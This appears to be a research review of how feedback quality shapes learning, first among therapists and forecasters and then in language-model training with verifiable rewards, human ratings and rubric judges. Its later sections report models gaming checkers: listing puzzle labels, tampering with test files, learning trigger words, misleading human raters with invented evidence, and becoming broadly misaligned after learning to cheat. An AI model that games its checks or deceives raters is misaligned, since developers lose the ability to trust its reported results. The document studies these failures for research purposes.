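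Feedback probably contributes to the difference between meteorologists and physicians, but the two professions differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much. Meteorologists also predict rain and temperature better than hail. Their training, employer and experience with percentages are the same in each case, so none of these can explain the gap. Hail is rarer, which gives them fewer outcomes to learn from, but it may also be harder to predict, which would leave them less to learn.

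### Psychotherapists who received outcome scores

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) analysed the records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at a US university counselling centre. The records covered an average of 4.7 years per therapist. Before each session, patients answered a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life.

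The therapists' patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But the average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations with each year of a therapist's experience, which would add up to about 0.12 over ten years, and by 0.002 with each further patient. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that the yearly decline amounts to about one fewer success in every 148 patients. This decline remained after they controlled for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment, and the therapist's age and caseload.

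Results improved over time for 67 of the 170 therapists (39%), but this does not show that all 67 became more skilled. Half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, so chance alone would push many of the individual trends up or down. The main statistical model, which accounts for this, found real but very small differences between therapists' trends.

The therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients. With each extra year of experience, the odds that a patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2%. They may have learned this because a patient who doesn't come back is a more visible failure than one who keeps attending without getting better.

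Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university clinic. They found largely no link between experience and any outcome, including early departure. This confirms that therapists did not improve on average, but not that they declined slightly. Germer and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to reach the same result.

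### Why the scores may not have been enough

Therapists in the American study could look at their patients' scores at any time, so hidden outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Goldberg and colleagues report that the therapists could use the scores "as they saw fit", so some may seldom have looked. Other research that Goldberg and colleagues cite found that therapists overestimate their own effectiveness and fail to recognise patients who are getting worse, so a therapist may see no reason to check.

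A therapist also learns little from a score about what to change. If a student's score worsens after the fourth session, the cause could be something the therapist said, an exam or the end of a relationship. The therapist never sees how the same student would have responded to a different approach. In AI training terms, the questionnaire gives outcome feedback on a long task but no step feedback.

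The scores are also noisy. Patients' improvement varied by about 1.1 standard deviations, and the therapist accounted for only about 1% of the variance, so therapists typically differed from one another by about 0.11. The average therapist had 39 patients in the data, and an average over that many patients is typically off by about 0.18 through chance alone. Most therapists therefore could not tell from their own scores whether they were better or worse than their colleagues. To detect a difference of 0.1 between two techniques with reasonable confidence, a therapist would need to try each on about 1,900 patients.

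A profession can learn from differences that are too small for one person to see. Larrick and Feiler note that medical students don't have to discover treatments by trial and error, because they start with what researchers have learned from thousands of earlier patients. Clinics could pool their scores in the same way. But a therapist would still need to practise the better technique until it worked in conversation with a real patient.

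The study had no comparison group without scores, so the feedback may have done some good. Without it, the therapists might have declined faster.

### Feedback combined with deliberate practice

Deliberate practice means working on a specific skill just beyond one's current level, with feedback and repetition. Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues (2016) studied a Canadian agency that tried to make it part of therapists' ordinary work. According to Addiction Counselor CE's *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement*, a training course based on their article, the study covered 153 therapists and 5,128 patients over seven years. The agency continuously collected outcome data and used them in staff training, where therapists discussed cases that were not progressing. The therapists also rehearsed particular skills and met an outside consultant for two hours each month.

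Therapists at this agency improved over time. Scott Miller, a co-author of both studies, describes the progress as "rather glacial" and attributes it to organisational support for the work. The contrast with the counselling centre fits the idea that therapists need help using their scores. However, the agency also had different patients, staff and management, and it introduced several measures at once, so the contrast doesn't show which of these mattered.

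Direct evidence for deliberate practice among therapists is mixed. In *The role of deliberate practice*, Chow and Miller (2015) found that therapists who spent more time trying to improve their skills had better results, but the analysis included only 17 therapists. *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, an entry in FORRT's replication register, lists one attempt to repeat the finding, by Janse and colleagues in 2022, and records it as a failure. Both studies concern hours spent on learning, some of which may have included little useful feedback.

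More intensive feedback may help with the client under discussion without making the therapist better in general. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study of 45 trainee therapists by Zumbul and Kivlighan. Supervisors met the trainees weekly and reviewed recordings of their sessions. As trainees gained hours of experience, their clients' distress fell, with an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But the benefit of experience was no stronger with later clients than with earlier ones. Chow concludes that what the trainees learned about particular clients did not transfer to others. Clients may instead have improved as treatment went on, while their therapists' hours rose at the same time.

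*Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (2024) describes a therapy service that measured results before and after it gave practitioners feedback on their own outcomes. Managers first introduced changes to improve patients' results. Practitioners then received individual feedback that drew on the principles of deliberate practice. Patients' outcomes improved, and the differences between practitioners shrank.

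This is better evidence than a comparison of two professions, because the work and the setting stayed broadly the same. But the management changes came first, and their effects may have lasted. Differences between practitioners can also shrink without any learning if the weakest leave, or if those who did unusually badly in one period have more typical luck in the next.

### Separating feedback from its rivals

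Researchers can partly distinguish poor learning from an unpredictable task by giving a statistical formula the same information as the professional. If the formula predicts better, the professional was not making full use of the information. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 such comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 and professionals in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65.

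The professionals may have learned the right cues but applied them inconsistently. In an experiment by Lewis Goldberg (1970), 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same scores. Clearer feedback might teach clinicians better weights, but it wouldn't necessarily make them apply those weights consistently.

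Researchers who compare experienced people with beginners can mistake selection for learning. If poor performers quit, those who remain will be better on average even if nobody has improved. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about the popular estimate that mastery takes 10,000 hours, which is based on people who had already become experts and probably had more talent than most. The therapist studies reduce this problem by tracking how each therapist changes over time.

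Good feedback also often comes with incentives to learn from it. A meteorologist's mistakes are public, and Larrick and Feiler suggest that professionalism and accountability make most forecasters study their results when they could ignore them. The fire commanders Klein studied risk their own lives. When an outcome stays hidden, the professional loses both the information and much of the pressure to use it, so comparing professions with good and poor feedback can't show which loss does more harm.

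Random assignment could separate the effect of feedback from the effects of selection and of differences between workplaces. MRI's *Becoming a More Effective Therapist* describes a trial at the Calgary Counseling Center that assigns 40 trainees to deliberate practice, best-practice supervision or the usual supervision. With about 13 trainees in each group, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

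## Training experiments on tasks whose answers can be checked

Lambert and colleagues coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in 2024 for Tülu 3, a published recipe for training a language model after pretraining. DeepSeek popularized the method in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with automatic checks and GRPO. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Other researchers have measured how often real checkers are wrong and have trained models on checkers with known faults.

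### How often checkers are wrong

Most errors by checkers that compare an answer with a key are rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35–58% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the key only in language, format or notation.

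Whether a checker accepts a correct answer can depend heavily on its settings. Xin (2026) tested four configurations of widely used math checkers on answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same software library gave different results on about half. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

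Most grading errors made by test suites are wrong answers that pass. Rajan (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, by searching for repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. The search succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% at the first attempt. Because the search looked for such repairs deliberately, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary attempt at a task would produce one.

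Answer keys tend to reject correct answers, probably because they list the answer in only one form, while test suites tend to accept wrong programs, probably because they try only a limited number of inputs. Tests can also be too strict. When language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps that Rajan had found, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

Sometimes the checker works but the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask a model to write database queries.

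Repairing these faults has brought modest gains. Xu and colleagues added a small language model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected, and the trained model's average score rose from 51.82 to 54.46. Another checker, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one at classifying fixed answers, but using it for training improved the result by only 0.8 points. A checker's accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how well it trains a model, and the type of error it makes is more informative.

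### Random errors

Some models learn well even when much of their feedback is wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B model on 57,000 math problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed every reward, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. When they reversed the rewards for 40% of the problems, accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. The peak was 75.85% with accurate rewards.

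The theory of random errors predicts this fairly well. When 40% of verdicts are reversed, the checker passes 40% of wrong responses and fails 40% of correct ones, so J is 0.2 and the model should still improve. At 50%, J is zero, and training did fail.

The theory fits the results less well for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. Llama's accuracy fell to zero when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. Llama also learned much less than Qwen from accurate rewards, and Lv and colleagues conclude that only models with strong reasoning abilities tolerate this much noise. The J formula does not account for a model's initial ability.

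The effect of wrong verdicts also depends on whether they apply to all the responses to a question or only to individual ones. In programming tasks, Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reversing verdicts on individual responses did more than slow training, contrary to what Lv and colleagues expected. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing the verdicts of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the score with accurate verdicts, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because GRPO compares the responses in a group with each other. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail, reversing all eight verdicts still leaves them equal, so the group has no effect. Reversing only one marks a failed attempt as correct and gives it a large advantage.

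Accepting wrong answers does somewhat more damage than rejecting correct ones, as the formula for small starting accuracies suggests. In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the wrong verdicts were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 when the verdicts were accurate. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) kept the length of training fixed, which left no time to make up for slower learning, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

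Lv and colleagues then trained the model without checking its answers. They chose 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning and gave the model 0.025 points for each one that appeared in a response, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, then declined because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after finding the correct answer. Lv and colleagues take the early rise as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning that the model learned in pretraining. Results with entirely random rewards, described below, also raise the possibility that the benchmark is a poor test of these models.

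### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced different errors into an otherwise exact checker and compared the results. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program generated new problems throughout, so the models could not memorise the answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B for 500 updates, then tested them on 500 new problems.

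| Checker during training | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
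| Passes any response naming a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors lowered Qwen's score by less than 4 points, even when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers. Wrong rejections that followed a pattern also did little harm, because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every response written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo stayed with English but added repetitive words that led the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay.

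Training suffered much more when the wrong answers that the checker accepted followed a pattern. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about the fiftieth update. In almost every group, every answer then passed, so progress stopped.

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. A model that had learned to start with the polite word still worked through the problem and mostly solved it, but one that had learned to name the programming language also wrote code it couldn't run, then made up a result. Since the checker passed these responses, training made them more common until the model hardly ever gave a correct answer.

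Egashira and colleagues found that two measurements taken before training help predict the outcome. The first is how often the trigger appears. The second is the average advantage that an exact checker would give responses containing the trigger, which shows whether they tend to be better or worse than average. They trained separate models with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, and describe four in detail.

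| Share of responses with the phrase before training | Average true advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally strong signs of a bad answer, but only the more common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions. The rarer phrase disappeared during training because the model earned most of its rewards from correct answers, which seldom contained it. The two phrases associated with good answers both became more common and stopped progress early.

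The checker's overall error rate was a comparatively poor guide to the quality of the trained models. In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, probably because it trained them to err consistently in one direction.

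The most harmful trigger did little damage when it produced a pass only half the time. The models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with the exact checker. Correct answers still passed every time, so a model that could solve more than half of the problems got more reward by solving them than by using the trigger. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen got worse for about 100 updates before starting to recover.

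Using an exact checker for some updates also helped. Using it for one update in ten prevented most of the damage from errors that had only stopped progress, but preventing the collapse required it for every second update. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer would therefore think the exact checks had failed if they looked only for the trigger, and might miss the trigger if they looked only at accuracy.

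Training in these experiments partly taught the models to be consistent. Without this training, Qwen solved 53.3% of problems at the first attempt when the researchers made its choice of words less random. With 16 attempts, it solved 93.8% at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained on the exact checker. This agrees with earlier comparisons in which base models caught up with trained models when they had many attempts. With the harmful trigger, Qwen solved only 4.0% of problems in 16 attempts, so the trigger did more than make it inconsistent.

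The results were similar with a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the errors were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic. A real checker can have several faults at once, and developers who knew about a fault as simple as a trigger word would remove it.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 of the tasks with the original tests as the checker, then trained the same model again with the extra tests, keeping everything else the same. Each condition had five runs of 400 updates, and Zhang had fixed the main analysis in advance.

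The original tests were leaky and inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but they did not make the resulting model noticeably worse. On tasks outside the training set, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

Some of the inflation came from errors in the stricter tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were really wrong. Most of the others failed because of errors in the extra tests, which shows how hard it is to measure a checker's error rate using a second checker that is also fallible.

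The share of accepted errors did not grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of updates. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category of mistakes, all 55 wrong programs were different. A trigger word works on every arithmetic problem, so each success makes the next more likely, but a wrong program that passes three tests for sorting a list doesn't help with a task about dates. This difference would explain why the models didn't learn to exploit the tests, although Zhang's experiment doesn't prove it.

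Developers can find such gaps in the tests before training, with little computation. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count predicted quite accurately which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the problem.

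The results were broadly the same with two other small models. But all three models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and the runs were short. A more capable model might find a weakness that many tasks share.

Errors in the answer key are another kind that a policy can't trigger, since the key is wrong whatever the model writes, but they can still do damage. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Keys made from the model's own wrong answers do more harm than random wrong keys because the model already tends to give those answers.

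### Models that found their own exploits

Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied models on puzzles that ask for a general rule. Suppose a puzzle shows a dozen animals, each labelled "allowed" or "not allowed", and the correct rule is that animals with more than two legs are allowed. The checker applies the model's rule to the dozen animals and compares the results with the given labels. A response that lists each animal's label will also pass, although it can't be used to label a new animal.

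Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with RLVR used this shortcut, one of them on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In one training run, true performance stopped improving after about 250 updates while the reward kept rising. Models used the shortcut more often after longer training and when they reasoned for longer. Unlike the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, a list of labels works on every puzzle.

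Helff and colleagues added a second check that tests whether the rule still holds after the objects are renamed, which lets a genuine rule pass but not a list. With this check, the reward stayed close to true performance, but the developer has to know which shortcut to rule out.

A model may also alter the checker, for instance when its programs run on the same computer as the tests. Wu and Tang (2026) observed a model whose first attempts to do this failed. It went back to solving the tasks, then tried again later and succeeded. By the end it was tampering with the checker in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of tasks. Tampering developed most readily when honest attempts seldom earned a reward, probably because a lone success in a group gets a large advantage. A task set that is too difficult may therefore encourage cheating as well as waste computing time.

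Many models never find such an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the chance to overwrite a test file, and only two learned to do it from rewards alone. They also trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six were cheating within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. The models probably differ in whether they discover the exploit, since training can reinforce it only after a model has tried it.

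Learning to cheat can affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where these worked. The model learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned, cooperating with malicious requests and sometimes trying to sabotage the work it was given. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely went away. The misbehaviour therefore seems to have depended more on whether the model associated cheating with wrongdoing than on the undeserved reward. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the leaky-test experiment read as honest attempts, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from them.

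### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards have a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing useful from them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
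| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some became worse. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the difference.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in the GRPO training algorithm that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards would otherwise push each token's probability up as often as down, but the limit slightly biases training towards what the model already tends to write.

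This model often wrote its reasoning as program code, without running it. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to more than 90%, but this seems to explain only part of the gain from random rewards. If both accuracies stayed the same, raising the share of code to 90% would bring overall accuracy to 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would bring it to 60.9%. Even the increase to 100% would add only 11.5 points, about half of what random rewards produced.

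*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model had seen the MATH-500 benchmark during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It could not complete any problems from a benchmark published after the model was released. Training on random rewards may therefore have helped it recall memorised answers.

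Wu and colleagues tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without any reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The theory predicts all three results. They also found that, before training, the model did much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat format. Much of its apparent progress during training was therefore getting used to that format.

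Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful directly. Clipping does make the model's responses less varied, but that alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, which would mean memorised benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. They argue that whether random rewards help depends on how strong the model already is.

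The evidence best supports memorisation as the main cause of the gain on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were newer than the models, random and other uninformative rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds evidence by identifying layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, and some of those questions may simply have become easier for the model. The gains in other model families remain unexplained. Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can harm it.

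The dispute also affects the evidence on random errors. The Qwen model that tolerated 40% reversed rewards could reproduce the end of 21.2% of MATH-500 problems, so part of its score may have come from recall. Recall is a less likely explanation for the result with new arithmetic problems, where the models also learned well from a checker that passed half of all wrong answers. But of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model, so researchers know much less about how other models respond to faulty checkers.

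### Whether marking each step helps

A correct final answer can hide faulty reasoning. In *Cliff* (2026), a model was trained on math problems while a second model, the teacher, read its reasoning and an automatic program checked its final answers. The teacher and the checker agreed on 85–90% of responses. In a noticeable share of the remaining cases, the checker accepted the answer but the teacher judged the response wrong. Some of these judgments were probably the teacher's mistakes, since a weaker teacher agreed with the checker less often.

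Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps in school-level word problems. Both led to about the same share of correct answers, but with feedback on final answers alone, more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a scorer, known as a process reward model. This scorer was better at choosing a correct solution from many candidates than one trained only on final results.

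Using a scorer to choose among finished solutions is easier than using it to train a model, because finished solutions don't change in response to the scores, while a model in training produces more and more of whatever scores well. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Agrawal and colleagues (2026) that used a step scorer's ratings as the reward. As the reward rose for a model with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

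Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found one reason for such failures. After training a model with a step scorer, they reworded its responses without changing the content, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The model had learned a style the scorer favoured. Attempts to fool the scorer before training had not exposed this weakness. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed step scorer also becomes less accurate during training, because the model's responses become less like the examples the scorer learned from.

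In these experiments, step feedback gave the policy more information but also more opportunities for reward hacking. When only the final answer is checked against a key, eloquent but empty steps earn no reward. A learned step scorer can show where an error might be, but it can also reward those empty steps. Human labels don't remove the problem, since Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' collection are wrong.

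Agrawal and colleagues avoided the collapse by using the step scorer only when every attempt at a problem had failed. GRPO learns nothing from such a group when answers are only checked against a key, so even rough scores can help. When at least one attempt succeeds, the reward depends only on whether each answer is correct. The policy therefore gains little by exploiting the scorer, because the scores affect training only on problems it would otherwise learn nothing from.

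A stronger model can also give detailed feedback by grading every token, as in Thinking Machines' distillation experiments. That model must already be good at the task, so this method can't replace an answer key for problems that no existing model can solve.

Formal proof comes closest to giving error-free feedback on each step. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it. An invalid step fails this check no matter how the proof is written. But somebody has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and the kernel doesn't check that translation. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which they proved mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, so proving them showed nothing about the intended problem,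 and others were impossible to prove.

Training can work even when the translation is imperfect. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a language model took the most common answer to a problem, translated the claim that this answer was correct into Lean and tried to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right, according to Gupta and Joshi. Training on them still worked about as well as training with an answer key. One of the models averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it was trained with the key. The remaining errors came mostly from translation, and the result gives no evidence that the model being trained had learned to cause them.

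## Training experiments on tasks without an exact check

Nobody can write an answer key for a condolence letter or a treatment plan, so developers who train models on such tasks need another source of reward. They can use people's ratings, a judge with a rubric, the model's own most common answer, later events, or a debate between two models. Researchers often test these substitutes on mathematics or reading questions, which have answer keys. They withhold the key during training, then use it to see which errors the substitute missed.

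### Human raters

People can rate responses to almost any task, but their ratings reflect only the faults they notice in the time they have. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to miss the same kinds of faults.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared what raters approved with what was correct. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Its reward came either from a general reward model, trained on the preferences of visitors to a chatbot comparison website, or from one trained on ratings of similar arguments. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. Human judges then evaluated responses from before and after training. The 35 hired readers had three minutes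 for each answer, and the 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong responses accepted before training | Wrong responses accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

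Correctness barely changed. The raters seemed to try just as hard, since they used the full three minutes on answers and spent slightly longer on programs than before. The trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote code that was harder to read. Raters then relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reported that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and that the reward model wasn't given the stories. When they used a newer model and gave the full stories to both the model being trained and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model and the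 shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

The re-run covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. The original figures are still evidence that people can miss more errors after a model has trained on an imitation of their judgement. But the model had little chance of learning to be right about a story it hadn't read, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary training teaches persuasion at the expense of accuracy.

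*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar conflict between ratings and honesty. Training on ratings raised the share of responses with a perfect score by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, this training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Raters can also be unreliable in a consistent direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at two collections of ratings used for this kind of training. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful. If their inconsistency had been pure noise, leaving them out would have changed the average much less.

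An AI assistant might help raters notice more, but they can also adopt its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The groups and the model often failed on different items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have been right on 78.0%.

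When raters saw three candidate answers from the model, they correctly answered only 20.6% of the items the model got wrong, down from 36.7%. Their accuracy on items the model got right rose by 7.3 percentage points, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), assistance stopped helping once the raters had become better at the task.

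### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, these labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is

sum of the weights of the items met / sum of all the weights.

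Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has four items.

| Item | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains how the dose of medicine depends on the baby's weight | 0.7 | No |
| Suggests light clothing | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. If the response only mentions "a suitable dose" and the judge accepts that as an explanation, the reward rises to 1. A better judge would avoid this mistake. If the response also recommends an ice bath, the reward stays the same, even with a better judge, because no rubric item covers ice baths.

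Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and compared it with one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. The rubric raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, which contains 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

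The quality of the rubric mattered too. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the score was 23.9% after training without a rubric, 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer, 35.9% with rubrics that it wrote after seeing one, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. About a third of the gain from the best rubrics therefore depended on already having a good answer to each question.

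Rubrics have also worked on longer tasks. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trained research agents, which search for sources and write reports, by giving credit to each search step that gathered evidence for a rubric item. These agents did better than the open research agents they were compared with.

GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards during training and graded the final responses, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because those questions have an answer key.

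### When the judge is wrong

Later work found that GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge to train against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used it to train a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, then repeated the training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies, all more capable than the judges, checked the verdicts but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92.1%.

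Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend.

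Before training, only 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts gave credit that the panel would have refused. But those mistakes made up a large part of what the model learned, as the theory of patterned errors would predict. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

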